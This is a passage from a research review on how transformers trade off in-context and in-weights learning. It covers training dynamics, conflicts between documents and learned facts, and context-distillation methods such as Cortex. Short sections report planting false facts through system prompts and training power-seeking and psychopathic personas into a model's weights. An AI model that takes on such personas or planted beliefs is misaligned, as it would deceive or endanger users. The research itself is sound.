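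2. In the second layer, the final character attends to the label whose record matches it.
3. The second layer copies that label to the output.

The hybrid strategy differs only in the first step. Each label attends to itself, and the first layer probably turns the label into a description of the character it was paired with in training. The record for 24 then describes A, whichever character comes before 24. The second layer matches and copies as before.

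To check this, Singh and colleagues took the second layer of the fully trained model and put it into earlier versions. All but the very earliest behaved as they had before the swap, including those that relied on the context. When the researchers instead froze the first layer partway through training, the model's behavior stopped changing at that point.

Sharing also helped in-context learning to appear. A new model learned very slowly when the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only the context could supply the answer. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a finished hybrid model. That layer had once been part of an induction head, so the researchers also tried layers from a model whose training data had never allowed in-context learning. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training worked, but later ones had become too specialized.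 Once a model had fully developed the hybrid strategy, in-context learning didn't emerge even on data that allowed it.

A small mathematical model reproduces this rise and fall:

loss = (in-context error + μ) × hybrid error + α × overlap

In-context learning and the hybrid strategy each need three components, two of which they share. The overlap is large when both unshared components are active, so α is the strength of the competition between them. The constant μ is the handicap of in-context learning. If μ is 0.1, the hybrid error is still 1 and there is no overlap, perfect in-context learning lowers the loss to 0.1, while a perfect hybrid would lower it to 0. When the hybrid's unshared component is slower to learn, in-context learning appears first and is then replaced by the hybrid, unless μ is 0, in which case in-context learning stays.

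This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. Normally, the character to identify and its match in the context were in different handwriting. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by using the same image for both, and in-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. The result also supports the earlier explanation that imperfect matching causes the fading.

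The shared second layer is the best evidence here for treating context and weights as one system. But the strategies share only the machinery for matching and copying. The pairing is in the context for one strategy and in the weights for the other, and only the pairing in the weights lasts beyond the session. A supporter of two stores could point out that the hippocampus also depends on the neocortex to rebuild what it recalls. The fading of in-context learning is harder for the two-store view to explain, because the theory gives no reason to expect a learner to lose the use of its fast store as its slow store improves.

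### Learning speed and capacity

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the outcome to how quickly each solution develops relative to the other. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested this idea directly. They generated sequences of ten symbols from tables giving the probability that one symbol follows another. A two-layer transformer could predict the next symbol by using an induction head to count what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any table. It could also identify which table from training had produced the sequence and use the probabilities stored in its weights.

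The transformer memorized the tables when the training data contained fewer than about 94 of them, and developed the counting solution first when there were more. Counting took about the same time to learn regardless of the number of tables, while memorizing took longer with each added table. When the researchers slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, the threshold doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use, the threshold rose tenfold.

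A small lead can decide which circuit dominates because training strengthens whichever one already predicts better. If one circuit produces 90% of the output and the other produces 10%, they receive the training signal in roughly those proportions.

Gibson and colleagues estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 tables. Between the two thresholds, counting appeared first and memorizing later replaced it. Above the second, the network apparently lacked the capacity to memorize the tables, so counting should last indefinitely. The solution that is learned faster therefore appears first, and the other can replace it only if the network has enough capacity. The counting and memorizing circuits shared a first layer that collected pairs of neighboring symbols, but they used different second layers. In the character task, the two strategies shared the second layer instead, so which parts overlap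 seems to depend on the task.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved how much a memorized solution can hold back the other. In a simplified transformer, once the weights have learned the common associations, the training signal for the in-context circuit shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

fraction = r + (1 − r)v

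Here r is the share of cases that involve rare tokens, and v is the share of the remaining cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. If r is 10% and v is 5%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%. If both are 1%, it is about 2%. Success with the weights now leaves the in-context circuit less to learn from, which is the reverse of Russin and colleagues' third principle. Burstiness counteracts this, because the signal roughly doubles if the relevant pair appears twice in a long context instead of once.

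These results fit a model in which both solutions learn from the same errors, as in the working-memory and one-system views. But in these experiments, in-weights learning competes with the ability to use a context, which develops over millions of examples. The closest parallel in the brain would be the development of the hippocampus, while complementary learning systems theory is mainly about what a working hippocampus does.

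### Erasing part of the weights

A model's weights include an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that stores much of what the model has learned about that token. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2025) replaced embeddings with random numbers to see whether models could still use the context. People can similarly tell from context that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug" without having seen the word before.

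Researchers tested versions of MultiBERT, a set of language models trained on books and Wikipedia, saved at different points in training. They used a simple classifier to tell nouns from adjectives based on the models' internal representations. For random tokens, the classifier succeeded early in training but did no better than chance by the end. Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, showed a similar decline. Tests with the noun and adjective swapped, as in "The happy is dog", showed that for real words the models came to rely more on the word and less on its position. This is a narrow skill, but the models had learned it from real text.

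The researchers then erased all the embeddings every 1,000 steps while training small models on an artificial grammar. These models kept the ability to handle unknown tokens but couldn't memorize anything about familiar ones. When the researchers stopped erasing partway through training, the models could do both, using memorized information for common tokens and the context for rare ones. A milder version, used while fine-tuning GPT-2 large, replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings at each step. This greatly improved the model's handling of simple logical arguments that contained an unknown token.

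Random embeddings test whether a model can still use context after losing what its weights held about a word. In ordinary models, this loss came to disable the use of context as training went on, but models trained with temporary erasing could still use context. The two kinds of learning can therefore be separable in a transformer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

### Building two stores into the model

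In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the conflict arises because a transformer represents both the context and the item to identify in the same list of numbers. In the character task, models that memorized well had clearly distinct representations for different characters, while models that used the context well had distinct representations for different contexts. It was hard to get both in one model.

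Their alternative, CoQE, processes the two separately. It keeps a learned description of every label in its weights. When a label appears in the context, a second network uses the examples to compute a new description that temporarily replaces the stored one. The model then compares the descriptions with the item it has to identify. This design resembles a fast store alongside a slow one.

They also tested it with token embeddings from three Llama models in place of the images. Guessing would give 50% on the in-context test.

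| Source of the embeddings | Transformer, in-context | CoQE, in-context | Transformer, in-weights | CoQE, in-weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49% | 75% | 99% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 80% | 99% | 97% |

This supports the theory's argument that a learner benefits from two stores, and suggests that an ordinary transformer lacks them. But separating the stores wasn't enough on the characters, where CoQE scored only 55% on the in-context test until Chen and colleagues added random noise during training. The noise raised that score to 91% but lowered in-weights accuracy from almost 100% to 89%. Without it, the context network gradually stopped responding to the context. Chen and colleagues also found that the weight penalty and a version of Anand and colleagues' erasing did worse than an ordinary transformer, so those remedies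 may work only in some settings.

### Evidence from larger language models

The closest evidence to practical use comes from Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, database queries and similar tasks, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. What mattered was how the examples related to the task at hand:

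- With randomly chosen examples, the models learned the task in their weights but gradually lost the ability to use the context. When a close match was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples.
- With the most similar examples, the models kept using the context but learned less in their weights. They were also more likely to copy an answer that didn't fit.
- With a mixture, including prompts that had one similar example among random ones, they kept both abilities.

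A retailer that fine-tunes its assistant with random past conversations in the prompt could therefore train it to ignore the one relevant case. These results make it likely that the competition also occurs in real language models. They don't show whether the two abilities share parts of the model, because Malu and colleagues measured only outputs.

I would be more cautious about the fading, because in the small experiments the context and the weights gave the same answer on every training example, which is rarely true of language. Small changes in design also mattered. When Singh and colleagues added ordinary blocks to their two-layer model and used fewer drawings of each character, in-context learning faded and then came back. By 2023, nobody had documented a general loss of in-context learning in a large language model, and the many rare words in text should delay such a loss. Limited capacity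 may also prevent it. Large models can't store most of their training text word for word, so they may be above Gibson and colleagues' second threshold for most of that text. If so, a large model would stop relying on the context only for things common enough to memorize.

A better test would be to train a large model from scratch on text that includes invented facts, such as the refund periods of fictional companies. Some facts would appear more often than others, and only some documents would state the refund period before using it. The researchers would run the four tests on many saved versions of the model. They would then disable the parts it needs for using these facts from the context, check whether it can still recall them from its weights, and do the same in reverse. Each ability should survive the loss of the other if context and weights are two stores, whereas disabling either should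 impair both if they are one system. The working-memory view also predicts that facts always stated in the context should enter the weights more slowly. The test would need an unrelated task for comparison, since disabling a large part of a model can damage everything it does.

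## What decides when the context contradicts the weights

The competition described so far takes place during training, but a trained model faces another kind when a document in its context contradicts a fact in its weights. Suppose a model has learned that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, and a web page in its context names somebody else. If context and weights compete as memory stores, the stronger memory should determine the answer. If the model weighs evidence, a claim from a reliable source should count for more than a rumor. Or the answer may depend on the task, with the model using the page when the user asks what the page says and its weights when the user asks who directed the film.

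### An old disagreement

Early results seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that supported a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were. Replacing Nolan's name in a passage about his career, for example, leaves other details that still point to him.

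Later evidence supports this. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with a single false sentence and with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made the false answer more probable in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. But coherence may not fully explain the effect. In Pythia-2.8B, placing an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often lowered it.

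### Five models and 450 facts

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a sentence that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director. There were three kinds of test:

- **Document alone:** The false sentence came just before the question.
- **After its own answer:** The conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed and gave the false sentence.
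- **With an instruction:** For 100 questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
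| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

Facts about famous subjects were harder to override. Jeripity Venkata measured fame by monthly Wikipedia views. After stating its own answer, Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the least viewed third of subjects and 71.7% of the most viewed third. GPT-5.5, Llama and DeepSeek showed similar differences, and Gemini showed hardly any.

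Stronger memories seem to override the context more often. However, once the model has answered, its answer is also text in the context, so the second test partly sets one piece of context against another. The form of that text matters too. When the user's message merely told GPT-5.5 what it had said before, the model still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports a related effect, in which models kept their trained answer less often when the researchers masked that answer in the document. The weights seem to have more influence when the context also contains the trained answer.

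Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found a practical use for this. They took questions that a model could answer correctly without help and added false facts to the context. An ordinary prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8.2% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0%. Pham and Tran then built a system that first had the model write notes from its own knowledge about the facts in the context. With this system, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama. The system also estimated how reliable each note was, so writing the notes may not account for the whole gain.

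Jeripity Venkata's study has several weaknesses. It has a single author, and a program scored the answers by matching strings, which can miss short surnames. The wrong answers were drawn at random, and some were impossible, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. When Jeripity Venkata dropped the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document alone, the effect of fame shrank by more than half, though it remained statistically significant. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so the false sentence must often have contradicted a wrong guess.

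### Whether an instruction settles the conflict

The instruction had by far the largest effect in the study, but the subject's fame still mattered. When the prompt told Claude to use its own knowledge, Claude gave the false answer for 11.8% of the obscure subjects and for none of the famous ones. This suggests that the task does not simply select a source, because fame should then have made no difference under that instruction.

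Llama's results allow a closer comparison because they are far enough from 0% and 100% in most conditions. The last column below uses log-odds, the scale on which Bigelow and colleagues' formula adds the influences of context and weights.

| Test of Llama 4 Maverick | False answers, obscure subjects | False answers, famous subjects | Difference in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document alone | 94.7% | 72.0% | 1.9 |
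| After its own answer | 84.6% | 53.8% | 1.6 |
| Told to use its own knowledge | 55.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |

If fame and the instruction each added a fixed amount, the last column would be constant. It is roughly constant, given that the last row rests on only about 33 questions in each group. The fit is worse for DeepSeek, where the differences are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6. Still, both models behave more as if the instruction were one strong influence on the answer than as if it alone decided the answer.

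Longer passages can also overcome an instruction to rely on the weights. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with such an instruction. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible false passage would attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 71.8% when the passage was false and implausible, and only 33.7% when it was false and plausible. The weights also affected accuracy when the task was to answer from the passage alone. It was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with the model's knowledge.

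These effects are much larger than GPT-5.5's 6.1% in the previous study, but the results come from different models and different tests. Jeripity Venkata used one false sentence and warned that it might contain errors, while Sun, Bai and Dredze used whole passages.

Conflict matters much less when a task requires little knowledge. Sun, Bai and Dredze found almost no effect when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models turned structured data into prose. On a five-point scale, the main judge, another language model, rated texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data. The difference was three to four times as large with a second judge model.

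### How well models weigh evidence

For a conflict in which at most one source is right, Pham and Tran give a formula for how a system should weigh them:

odds that the context is right = prior odds × evidence ratio

The prior odds compare how often the context is right in such conflicts with how often the model is. The evidence ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the context were right with how probable it would be if the model were. Suppose the pages from a search tool are right in 80% of conflicts and the model is right in 10%, so the prior odds are 8 to 1 for the page. The model then gives the same answer in six separate attempts. If that happens 20 times as often when the model is right as when the page is, the odds for the page fall to 8/20, or 0.4, which makes the model's answer 2.5 times as likely to be correct as the page's.

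No fixed preference for the context or the weights works well everywhere. Suppose a system gets one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. If it always follows the context, it will average 0.8 points where the context is right 90% of the time and −0.4 where it is right 30% of the time. The size of the disagreement doesn't show which source to trust either. The more the context changes the model's predictions, the more a method called AdaCAD strengthens the context's influence. On questions that Llama could answer without context, it answered wrongly for 69.7% of the false contexts with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

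Models respond to some signs of reliability. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 18 models on false facts expressed in 19 ways. Appeals to authority were especially persuasive and reports of somebody's belief, such as a brother's, were especially unpersuasive, which is sensible. But models were also unusually easy to persuade in the tone people use with small children, as in "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London," even though that tone is no evidence that the claim is true.

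The kind of fact also matters. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which context overrode facts that change often less easily than facts that never change. The reverse would usually make more sense, since a new document that contradicts the model is more likely to be right about who a country's prime minister is than about where someone was born. Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject their context. Conflicts are rarer in documents that real searches retrieve.

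Individual models don't have a stable preference either. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rewording the question changed the share of trained answers by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models generally kept the trained answer more often. Further training after pretraining made the Qwen3 models less likely to keep it and the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models more likely. Two companies' training can therefore shift the balance in opposite directions, even if neither company explicitly aims to.

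### Following a claim without treating it as true

A model can act on a false statement while its internal state still marks the statement as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a labeled part of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. On simple questions, only 9% of the model's answers used the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. When the researchers used a tool to translate the model's intermediate states into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often with a false fact in the prompt than with no fact.

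They then trained the model on documents about many invented facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact in the same labeled part. Training on 10,000 facts raised the 9% to 86% on facts the model had not seen. After training on about 1,000 facts, words about falsity surfaced no more often for false facts than for true ones. So training can change how much a part of the context influences the model. In the untrained model, the false sentence affected the answer but did not erase the conflicting knowledge, as we would expect if context and weights hold separate records.

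A model's explanation is a poor guide to what decided its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) collected 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs with the same answer (0.784 and 0.817, where 1 means identical). For example, Claude described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki under both prompts as a discoverer of comets and a guitar teacher, but it partly accepted the document's claim that he was a politician under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly differed when its answer did.

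### Authority directions

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examines how a claim's stated authority affects models internally. One prompt stated that the grass is definitely purple, and another mentioned an unverified rumor that it is. Both then asked for the color of the grass. Qwen2.5-7B gave the false answer in about 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones.

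The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took prompts in which the claim was true, so that context and weights agreed. They averaged the model's internal state at the last token, separately for high and low authority. The difference between the two averages is the authority direction.
2. They took matched pairs of prompts with a false claim and measured how far each state lay along this direction.
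3. They exchanged the two values, left the rest of each state unchanged, and did this at eight layers. Then they checked whether the answers had changed.

They measured the result by how much of the original gap in false answers disappeared:

gap closed = (rise for low authority + fall for high authority) / original gap

For example, if the exchange raised the low rate from 14% to 40% and lowered the high rate from 90% to 64%, it would close 52 points of the 76-point gap, or 68%. The figure was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, while exchanging values along random directions did almost nothing. If the direction accounted for the whole effect of authority, the two rates would trade places and the figure would be 200%, so even in Qwen it accounts for only about a third of the effect. The evidence is weaker for the other two models, where some control directions designed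 to resemble the models' normal variation had nearly as large an effect.

The direction also transferred poorly. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction estimated from the color questions closed only 9% of the gap, while one estimated from the material questions themselves closed 57%. In a test with facts about states and countries, the researchers could read the stated authority from a direction almost perfectly, but swapping values along it at any single layer hardly affected the answers. A model can therefore represent a source's authority in a place where changing it has little effect on the answers.

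Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, had more success across tasks. They compared a model's internal states with and without a contradictory passage, and used the average difference as a direction for pushing the model toward its context or its weights. A direction from one set of questions increased Llama-3.1-8B's use of its trained answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on another set, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on a third. Pushing toward the context improved the use of retrieved documents and long conversations in all four models they tested. This shows that one direction can control the choice in many settings, but not that the models use that direction without intervention, which Shih and colleagues tried to test.

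### Context heads and memory heads

Competition between the context and the weights would be easier to identify if each relied on different parts of the model. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some attention heads, which it called memory heads, promote the answer learned in training, while others, called context heads, promote the answer in the text. Disabling one type of head shifted models toward the answer promoted by the other.

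But heads don't have fixed roles. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested the small model Gemma-2b on questions about capital cities. They ranked its context heads by their influence when the context contained one false sentence. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false passage, two of the top four heads had the opposite effect. Disabling one of these two heads shifted the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and by 17 points in the opposite direction with the passage.

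The effects of disabling heads were also not additive. With the coherent passage, the trained answer had a probability of 3%. Disabling the most useful head raised it to 12%, and disabling the top three raised it to 24%, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 14%. Each head works on the output of earlier layers, so disabling one can change what another does. This favors the view that context and weights are one system, at least in how a model reaches its answer.

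### What the brain theory predicts

Complementary learning systems theory gives one reason to expect that famous facts will be harder for context to override. The slow store changes a little with each experience, so a fact that occurs often in training should be stronger in the weights. Almost any theory of memory predicts that repetition helps, so this prediction is not distinctive. The prediction also had exceptions. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, the frequency of a country's name made no difference for Qwen3-32B, the largest model. That model may have seen even the rare names often enough, or the frequency measure may not match its training data.

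The theory's five claims don't cover which store should determine the answer when the two disagree. We can't predict from them that the word "rumor" will weaken a statement, or that an instruction will reverse the outcome. Research on how people control what they retrieve from memory may explain similar effects in people, but that would not be evidence for the theory, which is about how the two stores learn. The working-memory view accounts for these effects somewhat better, since it compares the context to a brain region that maintains a goal or rule, and a goal could select which memory to use.

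The theory is more informative about what happens after the conflict. Replay could gradually add a correction to the brain's slow store, whereas a model's weights keep the old fact until someone trains the model further.

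## Whether information in context can be moved into the weights

According to complementary learning systems theory, moving a memory from the fast store to the slow one requires replaying the new material, mixing it with old material, and selecting what to absorb. Developers have built many systems that move the effect of a context into a model's weights, and for a few of these systems they have measured what happens when one of the three steps is missing.

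### Context distillation

Most of the systems use context distillation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, trace the method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and by Snell and colleagues in 2022. If the retailer wanted to move its 14-day refund rule into the weights this way, it would proceed as follows:

1. Make two copies of the model. The teacher has the refund line in its context, and its weights stay fixed. The student doesn't have the line, but its weights can change.
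2. Collect questions for which the rule matters, such as whether a customer can return a jacket that arrived three weeks ago.
3. Have the teacher answer each question.
4. Give both copies the question and the teacher's answer. At each point in the answer, both compute a probability for every token that could come next.
5. Change the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeat.

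The usual measure of the gap at each point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = sum over all possible tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose the next token in the answer is the number of days. The teacher gives "14" a probability of 95% and "30" a probability of 5%, while the student gives "14" 5% and "30" 95%. The loss is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.95), or 2.65. It falls to 0.09 when the student gives "14" 80% and "30" 20%, and to 0 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

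The retailer could also train the student on the teacher's written answers alone, but these contain only the token chosen at each step, without the probabilities of the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues taught a model with 120 billion weights to use new software libraries, matching the teacher's probabilities transferred 16.6 percentage points more of the context's benefit than training on the written answers. But in one of their tests with updated facts, ordinary training on the answers did as well as their best method.

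The student never sees the refund line, only cases where it makes a difference. In the brain theory, by contrast, the fast store replays the experience itself. Context distillation is closer to the way Lampinen and colleagues remedied the reversal curse, by having a model write out the consequences of its documents before training on them. The main practical difficulty with context distillation is finding the questions. Snell and colleagues' version assumes that somebody supplies them, which is hard for a new rule that no customer has asked about yet.

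### How Cortex works

Cortex, which researchers at ByteDance and Zhejiang University published in October 2026, has the model write the questions itself:

1. The model reads the new text and writes questions that anticipate when the text will be useful. It then answers them with the text in its context. In the tests with successive updates, a checker rejects questions that are off topic and answers that refer to "the context".
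2. The student trains on these questions and answers with the loss above. A second term in the loss compares the internal states of teacher and student after every layer.
3. Training changes only a small set of new weights in the feed-forward layers. One version of Cortex adds a correction to the existing weights there. The other adds new units and leaves the existing weights alone.
4. The training mixture also contains general questions and, after the first update, questions saved from earlier updates. Cortex keeps the saved questions but not the texts behind them. The model answers them again just before the new update, and the student trains to go on giving those answers.

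The second term builds on Dherin and colleagues' implicit weight changes, which make up for a missing context but differ from one query to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of inputs to a layer, one fixed set of new units can supply all the corrections exactly, provided there are at least as many units as inputs, no input is zero, and no two inputs are identical or exact opposites. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the set, so the model still needs training questions that resemble later ones.

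Training only the feed-forward layers also helped. Training the attention layers as well made both the transfer and the preservation of other abilities worse by about four points.

The source of the answers also mattered. In one comparison, Gemini 3 Pro answered the same questions in place of the 20-billion-weight model being trained. The trained model's accuracy on the updated facts fell from 89.5% to 21.4%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 75.8% to 15.9%. This resembles the difference between the penguin and the trout in McClelland's simulations, since a model's own wording presumably fits its weights better than another model's.

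### How much of the effect transfers

Zhang and colleagues use two rates. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that remains when the context is gone:

consolidation rate = (score after the update − score without context) / (score with context − score without context)

If a model answers 20% of the questions correctly without the context, 80% with it and 68% after the update, the update gains 48 of the 60 points that the context adds, so the rate is 80%. The retention rate applies to everything the update should leave unchanged, and is the score after the update divided by the score before it. A model that falls from 50% to 49% on unrelated questions has a retention rate of 98%.

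The longest test of Cortex updated 50 facts one after another in Qwen2.5-14B. The questions asked for each fact directly, in different wording, and as a step in a further inference. The original model answered 8.8% of them without the texts stating the facts and 88.1% with them. After all 50 updates, the version of Cortex with new units had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. The best consolidation rate among the older methods was only 28.5%, from ROME, a 2022 method that directly rewrites selected weights. ROME and three others also damaged the model's ability to end its answers, 86% to 91% of which got stuck in repetition or ran on to the length limit.

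The model could not use the updated facts as well as a person who had learned them would. It stated the new fact correctly 95% of the time, but correctly answered only 49% of the questions that required a further inference.

The results for other kinds of context varied a great deal. The ranges in the table cover both versions of Cortex.

| What the context contained | Model | Consolidation rate | Retention rate |
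| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to take on a persona | Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-14B | 95–100% | 99–100% |
| Documentation for 15 new software libraries | Qwen2.5-14B | 66–74% | 98–99% |
| Instructions to refuse questions about ten subjects | GPT-OSS-20B | 97–100% | 76–83% |
| Lessons from a game of household tasks | Qwen2.5-14B | 128–133% | 88% |

The personas were power-seeking and psychopathic, and a persona trained into the model worked about as well as a prompted one. The retention rate here measures only how fluent the power-seeking answers were, not whether the model had changed in other ways.

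Suppressing knowledge harmed whatever was close to it. Across three models, scores on questions about neighboring subjects fell by 9 to 20 points, while scores on a general reasoning test fell by at most 3.3. Interference should be worst where old and new material share the most weights, so the theory predicts this pattern. (A refusal is also no proof that the weights have lost the knowledge.)

In the household game, Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 59.2% of the tasks without the lessons, 84.6% with them in its prompt, and 93.0% after the update with new units. The update may have done better than the prompt because the student had also trained on 23 games that the model had won, which gave it more to learn from than the prompt offered. After an update that corrected its existing weights, GPT-OSS-20B did as well in the same game as it had with the prompt, but its score in mathematics dropped from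 71.4% to 0.

The consolidation rate can mislead when a context hardly helps. In a customer-service test, the context raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate only from 60.3% to 64.7%. An update that lowered success from 60.3% to 56.3%, a loss of four points, therefore has a consolidation rate of −92%.

### What happens without replay

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 facts but without the saved questions. The last column shows accuracy on the first 25 facts, each tested after 25 further updates.

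| Version of Cortex | Saved questions | Consolidation rate after 50 updates | Accuracy 25 updates later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New units | Yes | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| New units | No | 45.9% | 40.5% |
| Corrections to existing weights | Yes | 80.6% | 97.6% |
| Corrections to existing weights | No | 6.6% | 8.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that mixing in old material matters in language models, as the theory says it does in the brain. Both conditions learned each new fact about equally well at first, so the saved questions account for the later difference in retention. General questions stayed in the mixture throughout, and general abilities hardly declined. The models lost most of the material left out of the mixture but retained the rest. The runs with saved questions also trained for more steps, but extra steps on the newest fact alone would hardly have protected the older ones.

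The losses are surprising because Cortex never changes the weights that hold earlier updates. Facts that use separate weights can't damage each other in the network with two weights, but they can in a deep network, where a later update in one layer changes the input to the next. New units still gave far better protection than corrections to existing weights, as we would expect if less overlap means less interference. The version with new units also did better on the questions that required an inference, at 49% against 31%, so French's warning that less overlap also means less generalization didn't hold here.

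Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found much the same with a very different method, which writes new knowledge into the rounding gaps of a compressed model. After five further tasks, the model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first one. It kept 84.8% when they used replay, adding a sample of the earlier material to each new task. A model trained on all 3,000 facts at once still recalled more of them (61.2%) than one that learned them in sequence with replay (31.0%). Models also learned less from new tasks as the gaps filled up. In one run, the share of each new task that a larger model learned fell from 76% to 38% over six tasks.

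Forgetting can be reduced without replay, but the results are poor so far. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose which of its own layers to change for each new passage, rewarding it for both learning that passage and retaining earlier ones. After 100 passages, it correctly answered 20.5% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on one passage at a time. Always changing the last ten layers worked almost as well, at 20.1%. But the original model, without any of this training, answered 28.2% correctly. The trained model answered 35.4% correctly immediately after an update, so it had learned from the passages but then lost more than it had gained.

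Mixing wasn't enough in that study either, as a model trained on all 100 passages together scored 26.5%, also below the original model. All of these models trained on statements but had to answer questions, and Wang, Gupta and colleagues suspect a problem like the reversal curse. If they are right, the form of the material matters as much as the mixture, which would help explain why Cortex does better with questions about future use.

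### What the old material has to be

The brain theory leaves open whether the hippocampus or the neocortex supplies the old half of the mixture. Cortex falls between the two, storing the questions but generating the answers with the current model. Storing the original answers as well changed the consolidation rate by less than one point. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the model generates all the replay material itself, without a prompt or any stored example, and this still reduces forgetting. So, at least in a language model, a slow store can supply the old half of the mixture, and only the new material has to come from elsewhere.

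*CAMR* (2026) compared replaying random old examples with replaying those most similar to the new one, which should need the most protection if overlap causes interference. With four old examples for each new one, random replay scored about 8 to 13 points higher on all four measures, probably because random examples cover more of what the model could lose. With 16, replay by similarity did better on one measure but was still about 5 to 10 points behind on the other three.

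Replay matters less when the new tasks have a lot in common with the old ones. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied models that learned several kinds of reasoning problems in sequence through reinforcement learning. Without replay, their performance on earlier tasks fell by only 2.5 points on average, and in one of the five settings it improved. For a language model trained on algorithmic problems, replaying stored answers from earlier versions lowered the final average from 49.9% to 47.5%, while having the current model answer the old problems again raised it. These results are compatible with the revised brain theory, which requires mixing old and new material only when they conflict. But nobody measured in advance how well the tasks fit together, so the results are weak support for the theory.

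### Transfer in a single pass

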